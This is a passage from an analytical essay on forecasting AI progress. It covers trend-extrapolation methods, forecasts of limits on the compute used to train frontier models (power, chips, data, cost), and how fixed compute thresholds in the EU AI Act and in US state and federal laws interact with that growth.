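These cases prove very little by themselves, since anyone can cite solar power to argue that a trend will continue or clock speeds to argue that it will stop. Using a reference class limits this selectivity. The forecaster collects past cases that resemble the present one, counts how often the trend continued, and starts from that frequency before considering how the present case differs.

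It is hard to decide which technologies count as similar. A civil servant forecasting the price of solar panels in 1980 could have compared them with other ways of generating electricity, which would have given her little reason to expect a steep fall. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that coal has cost about the same for 150 years, apart from fluctuations by a factor of three or so, and that nuclear power has become two or three times more expensive. If she had instead compared solar panels with other mass-produced silicon devices, she would have expected a steep fall. The price of solar modules did fall, from $256 per watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, or by a factor of about 2,330 after adjusting for inflation.

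One remedy is to use every technology with usable data. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They tested six forecasting rules by hindcasting, which meant fitting each rule to the data up to some past year and comparing its forecasts with what came later.

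Of the rules compared, Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. In Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. In the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. A more complicated rule that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the team dropped it from the comparison.

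The two laws performed similarly because production also tends to grow exponentially. If a factory's total output doubles every three years and its costs fall 20% with each doubling, its costs also fall 20% every three years, and nobody can tell from the data whether time or production is responsible. The difference matters if production stops growing, because progress then slows under Wright's law but continues under Moore's law. A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the two laws usually err in the same direction, so agreement between them is weak evidence that their forecasts are right.

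### How quickly a forecast becomes unreliable

Farmer and Lafond wanted to know how wrong such forecasts are likely to be. They model the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost next year = log cost this year + drift + random shock.

The drift is the long-run trend, and the shocks are everything else, such as a shortage of silicon. A shock changes the starting point for every later year, so shocks accumulate, and a forecaster should start from the latest price and not from the long-run trend line. In its basic form, their formula for the typical squared error of a forecast is

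K² × (τ + τ²/m),

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes in the data. The first term in the brackets comes from future shocks. The second comes from misjudging the drift, a mistake that grows with every year of the forecast. The two are equal when the forecast looks as far ahead as the data go back.

For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond used a price of $0.82 per watt in 2013, a drift of −0.10 (about 10% a year), a K of 0.15 and 33 years of data. For 2030, 17 years ahead, the central forecast is 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or $0.15. The term in brackets is 17 + 17²/33 = 25.8. Multiplying its square root, 5.1, by 0.15 gives a typical error of 0.76 on the logarithmic scale. Farmer and Lafond widen this to about 1.03 because a shock in one year tends to carry over partly into the next. For the price to be as high in 2030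 as in 2013, it would have to exceed the central forecast by 1.7 on that scale, and the chance of that is about 5%. The table also applies their full formula to earlier years.

| Year | Central forecast per watt | Range with a chance of about two in three |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.64–0.86 |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.31–0.80 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.15–0.62 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.05–0.42 |

To test the model, Farmer and Lafond made over 6,000 hindcasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of data. The errors grew with the forecast horizon about as the formula predicts. These errors include the cases where trends broke, but the breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. At horizons beyond 11 years, there was some sign that progress was slower than forecast.

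Extrapolation can err in either direction. In 2013, Nagy and colleagues projected that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12. That was probably too optimistic, since the IEA put the average for large solar plants, which are cheaper, at just over 10 cents in 2017. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a 2021 comparison of expert and statistical forecasts for the costs of six energy technologies, in which costs mostly fell faster than either had predicted. Experts have also been too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond mention that, for several decades, forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

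They also found that technologies that improve faster have larger shocks. K, which measures the size of the shocks, is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement on the logarithmic scale. An AI time horizon that doubles every seven months improves by 1.19 a year on that scale, which would imply a K of about 0.92. With seven years of data, the typical error of a two-year forecast would then be a factor of 4.4 in either direction. For the law in the first section, which takes 24 months to pass and starts from a time horizon of one hour, the central forecast is still 11 hours, but the range runs from about 2.5 to 48 hours. This is only a rough guide, because the length of a task is not a cost and hardly any technology in the data improved nearly as fast. Still, it suggests that extending a single line through METR's points to get one number for two years later is far too confident.

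### Expecting a trend to last as long again

Alexander's essay is about what to assume when nobody understands a trend well enough to model it. He agrees that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, but objects to people who conclude that the change is about to happen. Besides the IEA, his examples include the United Nations, which kept projecting that falling birth rates were about to level off in countries where they then kept falling.

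His default is Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. The reasoning is that an observer is equally likely to be at any point in the trend's life, because she has no reason to think she has arrived at a special moment, such as the very end.

If the AI trend began in 2019, it is seven years old. It will end within two more years only if more than 7/9 of its life is already over. An observer who is equally likely to be at any point in that life has a chance of 1 − 7/9, or about 22%, of being in the last 2/9. The chance that the trend ends within four years is 1 − 7/11, or about 36%, and the chance that it ends within seven is 50%, so the median is seven more years. Alexander also calls this the average, but the average under this rule is infinite because a few trends last so long.

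The obvious weakness is that the forecaster is free to choose the start date. The table gives results for four start dates that someone could defend in 2026.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance that it ends within two years | Even chance of lasting until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010: rapid growth of training compute | 16 years | 11% | 2042 |
| 2017: Alexander's earliest date for AI | 9 years | 18% | 2035 |
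| 2019: his main date | 7 years | 22% | 2033 |
| 2024: possible speed-up in METR's time horizon | 2 years | 50% | 2028 |

A defender of the rule can reply that these rows apply to different questions. An official who only needs to know whether AI will keep improving can use one of the older dates. An official whose plan depends on the time horizon doubling every four months is relying on the fastest recent growth rate, which has the shortest record. That rate is only about two years old, so the official should give it no more than an even chance of lasting another two years.

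Survivorship bias is a subtler problem. People rarely chart trends that ended after a year, so the famous trends make persistence look more common than it is. The rule partly allows for this, because it only concerns trends that have already reached a given age. But the same bias affects the databases that people use to support the rule. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, because these had not clearly improved over the whole period. Their results therefore apply to technologies that keep improving, and a forecaster can't be sure in advance which ones will.

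The moment of observation may not be random either, because people start asking whether a trend will last once it has become spectacular, which could be late in its life. By 2004, processor clock speeds had been rising for 33 years, counting from Intel's first microprocessor in 1971. Under the rule, the chance of the trend ending within two years was 2/35, or 6%, and it ended almost immediately. A 6% event happening once doesn't refute the rule, but an engineer who knew about the heat problem would have given a much higher probability.

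The most serious objection, familiar from the pandemic, is that a chart doesn't show why growth should continue. Alexander accepts this and intends the rule for people who have no causal model. He asks anyone who expects AI progress to stop soon either to produce such a model, with numbers, or to explain why they aren't using the default. This is fair, but the default still gives a 36% chance that the trend ends by 2030, which is much too high for a government to plan only for continued growth.

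A causal model does not guarantee an accurate forecast. The IEA's analysts had one, in which government policy drove the growth of solar power, but their forecasts for the years to 2024 were far less accurate than a straight line extended on a logarithmic scale. They held policy constant although it had been changing for years, and they had no measurement showing that it was about to stop changing. The engineers who worried about heat in computer chips also had a causal model, and they were right. They could measure the heat coming off each square millimetre of a chip and knew how much a chip could stand. When someone claims that AI progress is about to end, an official can check whether the claim has similar support by asking what exactly is running out, how much of it is left and how fast developers are using it up.

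## Forecasts that the growth of computing power would have to stop

Since 2018, researchers have repeatedly asked how long the compute used to train the largest AI models can keep growing. Most estimated when the resources needed for that growth, such as money, chips and electricity, would run short. Some wrote for governments and gave dates, so their forecasts can be compared with what happened.

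### The 2018 trend and the case against it

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is 11.5-fold growth a year. In total it had grown more than 300,000-fold, compared with the 7-fold growth that would have come from doubling every two years, as in Moore's law. OpenAI advised people to prepare for systems far more capable than those of the day as long as this growth continued. Less than two months later, Carey (2018) objected in a guest post for the research group AI Impacts that if compute kept growing this fast, experiments would soon become unaffordable.

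In *AI and Compute* (2022), Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser made the same case to policymakers in much more detail. They worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. They used the prices Google charged for renting its AI chips to calculate what a model on OpenAI's trend line would cost at later dates.

| Date | Cost of the largest training run if the trend held |
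|---|---|
| End of 2021 | $450 million |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion, as much as the National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13 billion, as much as the search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | $450 billion, as much as a year of the Apollo programme at the same share of GDP |
| June 2026 | The whole of US GDP |

Even if the compute that a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would still pass US GDP in May 2027, because on the trend, compute doubles seven times every two years.

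A forecast based on the supply of chips gave a similar date. Lohn and Musser estimated, probably too generously, that 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year and lasted three years. By December 2025, a single model on the trend line would need all of them for their entire working lives. Having ten times as many chips would delay this by only a year.

Lohn and Musser's third argument, about engineering, was that managing the traffic between chips was arguably the main obstacle to larger models. The largest models no longer fit on one chip, so developers split them up, and the chips have to keep sending each other results. Megatron-Turing, a 2021 language model, needed 280 chips to hold one copy.

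"AI and Compute", a 2022 paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concluded that the growth trend in computing power used to train the largest AI models would break within two to three years at the latest and might already have done so. It expected future progress to depend more on better algorithms, so it advised governments to concentrate on training and attracting researchers instead of simply outspending rivals on compute.

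### What the forecasts got right

OpenAI's trend did break. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly one-ninetieth of what the trend projected for that date. Lohn and Musser were also right that growth would probably slow rather than stop abruptly.

But growth after that was still extremely fast. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. The largest training run known to Epoch AI as of July 2026, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 1,600 times as much in five years, or 4.4-fold growth a year. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommends four- to fivefold growth a year as the baseline for forecasts, before adjusting for bottlenecks.

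Part of the apparent slowdown arises because OpenAI measured the original trend from only about 15 systems. Its rate of 11.5-fold a year would have multiplied compute by 200,000 in five years. With a much larger database, Epoch AI found that compute grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2022, doubling every six months. Lohn and Musser were therefore partly refuting a growth rate that was too high to begin with. The British modellers of March 2020 used a growth rate that was too low, and in both cases the error affected the forecast more than anything else did.

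A proof that a trend can't continue doesn't establish how fast growth will be afterwards. An official who read in 2022 that a slowdown was coming could have planned for growth of 50% a year, which would have been far too low. The advice about outspending rivals looks weaker now for the same reason. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Lohn and Musser's warning that a few rich organisations might come to control the field looks more accurate. Five large technology companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

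CSET's later report, *Summary of Scaling AI*, again described demand for the largest models as slowing. Its main new argument was that spending more on computing brought diminishing returns. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million had increased the share of AI-written programs that worked from about 65% to 75%, but CSET projected that a $1 billion model would reach only 80%, and a $1 trillion model 90%.

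The same report gives two reasons to doubt that these numbers justify an end to spending. The best actual results were already above 90%, because people had found cleverer ways to use existing models. CSET also accepted that a small improvement might be enough to make a model valuable or dangerous. In March 2024 another Washington think tank, CNAS (2024), reached nearly the opposite conclusion about growth. It thought that, within the limits it expected on cost and hardware, private companies could reach about a million times GPT-4's training compute, counting better algorithms as extra compute.

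### Adding up the inputs

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* examined the constraints again but allowed the supply of each input to grow. The largest training runs at the time used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If they kept growing fourfold a year for six more years, they would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, and Epoch AI made this its target. For each input, it then estimated the supply in 2030, the share that one developer could get, and the largest training run that this share would allow. The lowest of these estimates is the limit on the size of a training run.

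Electricity shows how this works. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a large 2024 model, on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip needed about 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, which makes 27 megawatts in total. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large, but Epoch AI expected three changes to reduce its power needs:

- Chips would become 4 times as energy-efficient.
- Less precise arithmetic would double the efficiency again.
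- Training would last 3 times as long, which spreads the same work over more days.

Together these give a factor of 24, so the run would need only about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, or around 6 GW.

On the supply side, US data centres had a capacity of about 40 GW. At 15% growth a year, they would reach 90 GW by 2030, with 60 GW of that going to uses other than AI. If the largest AI company had a third of the remaining 30 GW and put 80% of its share into one training run, the run would have 8 GW. That is barely enough, and the company would have to train the model across many sites.

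Chips were the next tightest constraint. The run would need the equivalent of almost 20 million H100s. If one developer could get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to be about 100 million. The bottlenecks in production were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and the specialised packaging that joins the two. Epoch AI expected chip production to grow by between 30% and 100% a year.

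Data was the most uncertain constraint. The public web holds about 500 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 30 times the largest known training dataset. Developers usually increase model size in proportion to data, so 30 times the data allows 30 × 30 = 900 times the compute, or about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Web text alone would therefore fall short of the target. Images, video and AI-generated text might make up the difference, though Epoch AI left AI-generated text out of its estimate.

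The most distant limit was latency, the minimum time that each step of training takes. A model learns from one batch of data after another, and each batch has to pass through the model's layers in order, so a nine-month run can fit only a limited number of steps, however many chips the developer owns. Adding chips allows bigger batches, but increasing the batch size beyond a certain point brings little benefit.

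| Constraint | Largest training run in 2030 (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 150,000 to 5 million |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. This is far from certain, because its ranges are wide and the low ends for power, chips and data are all below that figure. But even at the low end for power, compute would grow from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in six years, or 2.7-fold a year. So if Epoch AI's ranges are roughly right, a physical shortage would slow the growth of compute considerably but wouldn't stop it before 2030.

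### How the constraints look in 2026

Data centres are growing about as fast as the projection requires. Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. By July 2026, the largest site had a power capacity of about 1.1 GW and had cost $35 billion. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* finds that the power needed to train leading models doubles every year. If the largest site's power capacity also doubled every year, it would pass 6 GW around the end of 2028. Developers would not use all of that for training. Epoch AI estimates that AI's power demand is split about equally between training, experiments and running models for users.

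Grid approvals are harder to speed up. Companies can build gas or solar plants in under two years, but in 2024 a new US power plant waited about five years on average for permission to connect to the grid, and a new transmission line took about ten. With an average wait, a plant would have had to apply in 2025 to power a training run in 2030. Developers can avoid some of this delay by generating electricity on site, but Epoch AI doubted that any power station then planned in the US could supply a single site with more than 3 GW by 2030.

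Chip supply has grown quickly too. By January 2026, the world had AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). According to Epoch AI, the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant. If the total stock also grows 2.5-fold a year, it will reach the equivalent of 100 million H100s in early 2028.

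The supply of memory could still prevent computing power from growing 2.5-fold a year. In 2024, one analyst firm expected the output of high-bandwidth memory to grow 45% a year until 2028. At that rate, chip designers would have to get about 70% more computing out of each unit of memory every year to sustain 2.5-fold growth.

Some of the growth in training compute has come from longer training runs, a source that will run out soon. Runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* projects that they will last a full year by around 2029, with a range from 2026 to 2036. Runs longer than a year make little sense, because newer chips and algorithms would overtake them before they finished. If runs stopped getting longer, compute growth would slow from fivefold a year to 3.6-fold.

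Construction times may slow growth even earlier. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a company investing less than $30 million can rent chips almost immediately. Buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year, and building a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years. Very large data centres with their own power plants, which cost $10 billion to $30 billion, take two to three years. If companies wait to see the results of one investment before making another ten times as large, investment can grow tenfold a year with a one-year delay, but only 2.2-fold a year with a three-year delay. Companies can avoid this slowdown by ordering before they see the results, but they then risk far more money without knowing whether the larger investment is justified.

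None of this has yet ruled out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. To reach that from Grok 4's level of compute, training runs would have to grow about 3.8-fold a year from July 2026. Grok 4 still held the known record that month, a year after its release. Companies rarely publish these figures, so it is hard to tell whether training runs stopped growing or developers stopped disclosing how much compute they used.

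### Who would pay for a $135 billion training run

In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI still judges that every input can feasibly keep growing until 2030, and it lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a break in the trend. Training costs have risen more slowly than training compute because chips' performance per dollar has improved, by 49% a year since 2023 according to Epoch AI. If spending on training grows 3.5-fold a year, compute grows 3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2-fold, which is close to the observed rate.

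Estimates of how fast training costs grow differ, partly because they include different costs. Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, considered only compute, and their doubling time implies growth of 2.8-fold a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cites growth of 2.4-fold a year for costs that include research staff. If a training run cost $100 million in 2023, seven years of 2.8-fold annual growth would raise the cost to about $135 billion (100 million × 2.8⁷).

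| Growth in cost per year | Cost in 2026 | Cost in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4-fold | $1.4 billion | $46 billion |
| 2.8-fold | $2.2 billion | $135 billion |
| 3.5-fold | $4.3 billion | $640 billion |

All three rates look too high for 2026. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a leading training run at about $500 million early that year, which would mean the cost has grown only about 1.7-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a leading run would cost just over $4 billion in 2030. Either the public estimates are too low, or developers have been spending their extra money on something other than single training runs.

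The developer also needs access to the machine, which costs more than the run. If recent trends continued, the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would cost $200 billion and need 9 GW of power, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. If the machine lasted four years, a six-month run would use up an eighth of its value, or $25 billion. But somebody would have to provide the full $200 billion first, and would lose much of it if demand for AI collapsed halfway through those four years.

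Large technology companies have so far paid for most of the construction out of their profits, but that is becoming impossible. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or find new investors. Anthropic's spending on compute has reached an annual rate of almost $40 billion and is growing fourfold a year. Two more years of growth at that pace would bring it to about $640 billion a year.

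If a company keeps half of its revenue after paying to run its models, a $135 billion training run needs $270 billion in revenue to break even. That is 0.45% of the roughly $60 trillion that workers worldwide earn each year, by Epoch AI's figure. Earning that much seems achievable if AI can do a substantial share of office work. But if costs keep rising 2.8-fold a year, a run in 2033 would cost $3 trillion and need revenue worth about 10% of all wages. Around 2035, a run would cost as much as the US economy now produces in a year.

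Lohn and Musser's argument from cost therefore still holds, but the slower growth rate moves its date back by about nine years. Investors could easily lose patience before then, though the timing of that is much harder to predict than the timing of an electricity shortage. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* mentions disappointing revenue, war and political instability as things that could turn markets against AI.

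### Compute moves to reasoning and to running models

Even a correct forecast of training compute would have been a poor guide to capability in 2025. OpenAI has not published the figures, but GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a difference of about a year of progress at the usual rate. This is a problem for laws that use training compute to decide which models to regulate.

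Much of the gain came from reasoning training, in which developers have a model work through problems step by step and reward it for correct answers. This was a very small part of training at first, so increasing it was cheap. Suppose the original training costs 100 units and reasoning training costs 1. Making reasoning training ten times as large raises the total by 9%, from 101 to 110. A second tenfold increase raises it to 200, and a third raises it to 1,100, which is 5.5 times the previous total.

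Growth in reasoning training can therefore outpace growth in total compute for only a few years. In the OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) expected that growth to slow by 2026 for this reason. The philosopher Toby Ord likewise argues that progress will slow appreciably from 2027. He is also concerned about the cost of inference (running a model after training). Developers pay for training once, but if a model performs better only because it works longer on each answer, somebody has to pay for that work every time.

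Epoch AI disputes Ord's reading of inference costs. It estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. These estimates don't settle the dispute, because Ord is concerned with the cost of the best performance available, which can rise while older capabilities get cheaper. Still, if the time horizon doubles every four months, the best models will handle tasks 8 times as long after a year. If cost rises in proportion to task length, even a 9-fold fall in prices would keep these longer tasks about as cheap as the shorter ones are now. Ord's argument holds only if costs rise faster than task length, or if prices fall more slowly than they have.

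The competition for chips between training and inference may be a more immediate problem. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that demand for inference appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Better chips and software helped the capacity to run AI agents grow 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Still, a company with too few chips has to choose between serving paying customers and training its next model.

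Training a single model could in principle take a much larger share of the available computing power. If the 15 million H100-equivalents of early 2026 ran for 100 days at 40% of their maximum speed, they would perform about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, which is 100 times Grok 4's training compute. A company or government that cared enough about one model could greatly exceed the record without waiting for more chips, but it would have to take existing chips away from other users.

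Improvements in algorithms make the effect of any compute shortage still harder to predict. Lohn and Musser cited a 25-fold improvement in the efficiency of image recognition between 2012 and 2018, or about 1.7-fold a year, and judged that algorithms could not make up for slower growth in compute. The estimates for language models are higher but very uncertain. If compute growth halved from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, the combined growth of compute and algorithms would fall from between 10- and 30-fold a year to between 5- and 15-fold. These ranges overlap, so compute growth could halve and nobody could tell from the combined figure.

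## Laws that turned the growth of computing power into a fixed number

Several governments decide which AI models to regulate by setting a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, give the usual reasons for using compute: it tends to rise with a model's capabilities, and it is easier to measure than a model's other inputs.

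The thresholds are fixed numbers, while the compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year. If lawmakers want the duties to reach only a handful of leading developers, they are assuming that this growth will soon stop or that somebody will keep raising the thresholds. If they think models become dangerous at a certain amount of compute, it doesn't matter how many models pass it, but they are assuming that this amount will stay the same as algorithms improve.

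### The thresholds and their legal status

| Law or bill | Threshold (operations) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | President Biden signed it in October 2023; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Duties for models above the threshold began in August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The governor signed it in September 2025 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | The governor signed the final version in March 2026; it takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
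| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ | The governor signed it in July 2026; it takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Frontier Act (US House of Representatives) | 10²⁶ | Its sponsors introduced it in July 2026, and the House referred it to committee |

The American threshold comes from the executive order that required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report to the federal government, as the law firm McDermott notes in *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Trump revoked the order a month before xAI released Grok-3, the first notable model that Epoch AI estimates exceeded the threshold. The European threshold is ten times lower, and GPT-4 passed it in March 2023, before the EU had settled the terms of its law.

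New York's law originally covered models that both used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops the cost test but keeps the 10²⁶ threshold. Like California's law, it reserves the heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

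### What growth does to a fixed threshold

Ten times the compute of today's largest training run may sound like a generous margin. The number of years until a run crosses it is

log 10 / log(annual growth factor).

The computing power used in the largest training run grows tenfold in 1.7 years if it increases fourfold a year, and in 1.4 years if it increases fivefold. A law that takes 24 months from first draft to entry into force would be out of date before it applied, because the largest run would have grown 16- to 25-fold by then. The executive order's threshold was about five times the computing power used to train GPT-4. Grok-3 came out less than two years after GPT-4, and its training used more than four times the threshold.

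The number of models above 10²⁵ has also risen quickly. Kumar and Manning give 4 at the end of 2023 and 24 a year later. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 and could not rule out another 22. When Epoch AI inferred compute from test scores, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Twelve of the 33 models are within that factor of the threshold, though it had better data for some of them. Inflection-2.5's developer says the model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would put it just below 10²⁵, but Epoch AI counted it because it outperforms an older model that had reached the threshold. A regulator can demand the true figures, but it has to know which companies to ask.

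Kumar and Manning forecast the count up to 2028 by projecting the world's total AI compute, which grows 4.1-fold a year in their central case. They reached this rate by weighting estimates of 3.4 and 6.3, and they call the weights subjective. They then assumed that 40% of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among large and small models as developers had done in the past. In 2023, for example, about 90% went to models that used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets.

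| End of year | Models above 10²⁵ | Models above 10²⁶ | Models above 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

In this forecast, compute grows exponentially, but the number of new models above a fixed threshold rises by about the same amount each year. Only about 15 new models a year come within an order of magnitude of the largest run. The largest run moves about 0.6 orders of magnitude further above the threshold each year, so each year brings roughly 9 more new models than the year before (0.6 × 15). This is close to the table, where the number of new models above 10²⁵ rises from 32 in 2026 to 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. Kumar and Manning warn that the increase could strain regulators, and it probably would, but needing 50%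 more capacity after two years is an ordinary staffing problem for an agency.

Kumar and Manning report that their ranges contain every count observed from 2020 to 2023, but this is weaker evidence for the forecast than it seems, because they had fitted the model to data from those years. The number of models covered by a law will also differ from the number in the table. Some models are available only in China, which would lower the number, and companies that modify someone else's model may have duties too, which would raise it.

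Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds* (2025) similarly forecasts about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Its conservative scenario assumes that AI progress disappoints, investment in the largest computing cluster levels off at $30 billion, and only three models a year come near the compute record. The number of models above 10²⁶ still rises from about 10 in 2027 to 61 in 2030, because other developers keep passing a threshold that the leaders passed years earlier. A slowdown in compute growth, whether from a shortage of power, chips or money, would therefore only delay the problem.

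### Dangerous models below the threshold

A fixed threshold can also miss models that it should cover. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations in 2026 will take about 10²⁵ in 2028. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from twofold to sixfold a year, which puts the 2028 figure between 2.5 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁴. A model with the capabilities that the American laws were meant to cover could then fall below the American threshold, and possibly the European one too.

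Because compute is growing, a regulator who starts with a threshold of 10²⁶ would have to raise it to about 2 × 10²⁷ after two years to keep the number of covered models roughly steady. But because algorithms are also improving, she would have to lower it to about 10²⁵ to keep covering the same capability. These thresholds differ by a factor of more than 100, and any value between them would achieve neither aim.

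The American laws suggest that preventing serious harm matters more than singling out the most advanced models. California's SB 53 addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definitions in New York and Illinois are almost identical, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Such harm would be as bad in 2028 as in 2026, even if the model that contributed to it were by then far behind the best. Better defences might make an old capability less dangerous, but a regulator would need evidence of that before raising the computing threshold.

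Compute is also shifting from training to use, which causes a different problem. New York's definition of training compute includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward), so it covers the reasoning training behind much of the progress in 2025, but it leaves out the compute a model uses to answer questions. A company could train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, let it work a hundred times as long on each answer, and stay below the threshold. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone* says companies reportedly stopped seeing enough return from ever larger initial training runs in late 2024, though it argues that the race to scale them up isn't over.

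Nobody outside the companies knows how far this shift has gone. Kumar and Manning's figure of 40% for training in 2025 comes from a forecast in which the share falls to 20% by the end of 2027. They also cite an Epoch AI model in which the share falls from 90% in 2024 to 70% in 2028. Experts disagree so much about how developers use their compute that legislators can't be confident training compute will remain a good measure of risk.

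### Giving someone the power to change the number

The simplest fix is to let an agency change the threshold. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act allows this, and Kumar and Manning note that the threshold can be raised or lowered. This approach depends only on officials noticing a change in the trend and responding quickly enough.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have given the state's Attorney General a similar power to adjust which developers the law covers, but legislators removed it to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The Department of Technology will recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, which take effect only if the legislature passes them. New York's first report with recommendations is due a year later. An earlier text of the Illinois law, the Illinois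 General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, set January 2029 as the date for that state's first recommendations. On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, 24 models will have passed 10²⁶ by the first of these dates, 47 by the second and 81 by the third.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the threshold but not lower it. The Under Secretary would review it at least every two years, and any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication. If reviews were two years apart, the largest training run could grow 32- to 56-fold between one review and the date the next change takes effect.

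Raising the number makes sense if one assumes that compute will keep growing and that only the models trained with the most compute will become more dangerous. But the bill also requires the Under Secretary to consider improvements in algorithms, which are a reason to lower the number. If she found that much smaller models had become dangerous, she would have to ask Congress for a new law to lower it. The one-way rule does protect small developers from a regulator suddenly extending the law to them. The rule would matter more because the bill would also stop states from imposing similar duties of their own. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), that clause is aimed at laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois.

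### Tying the threshold to the largest training run

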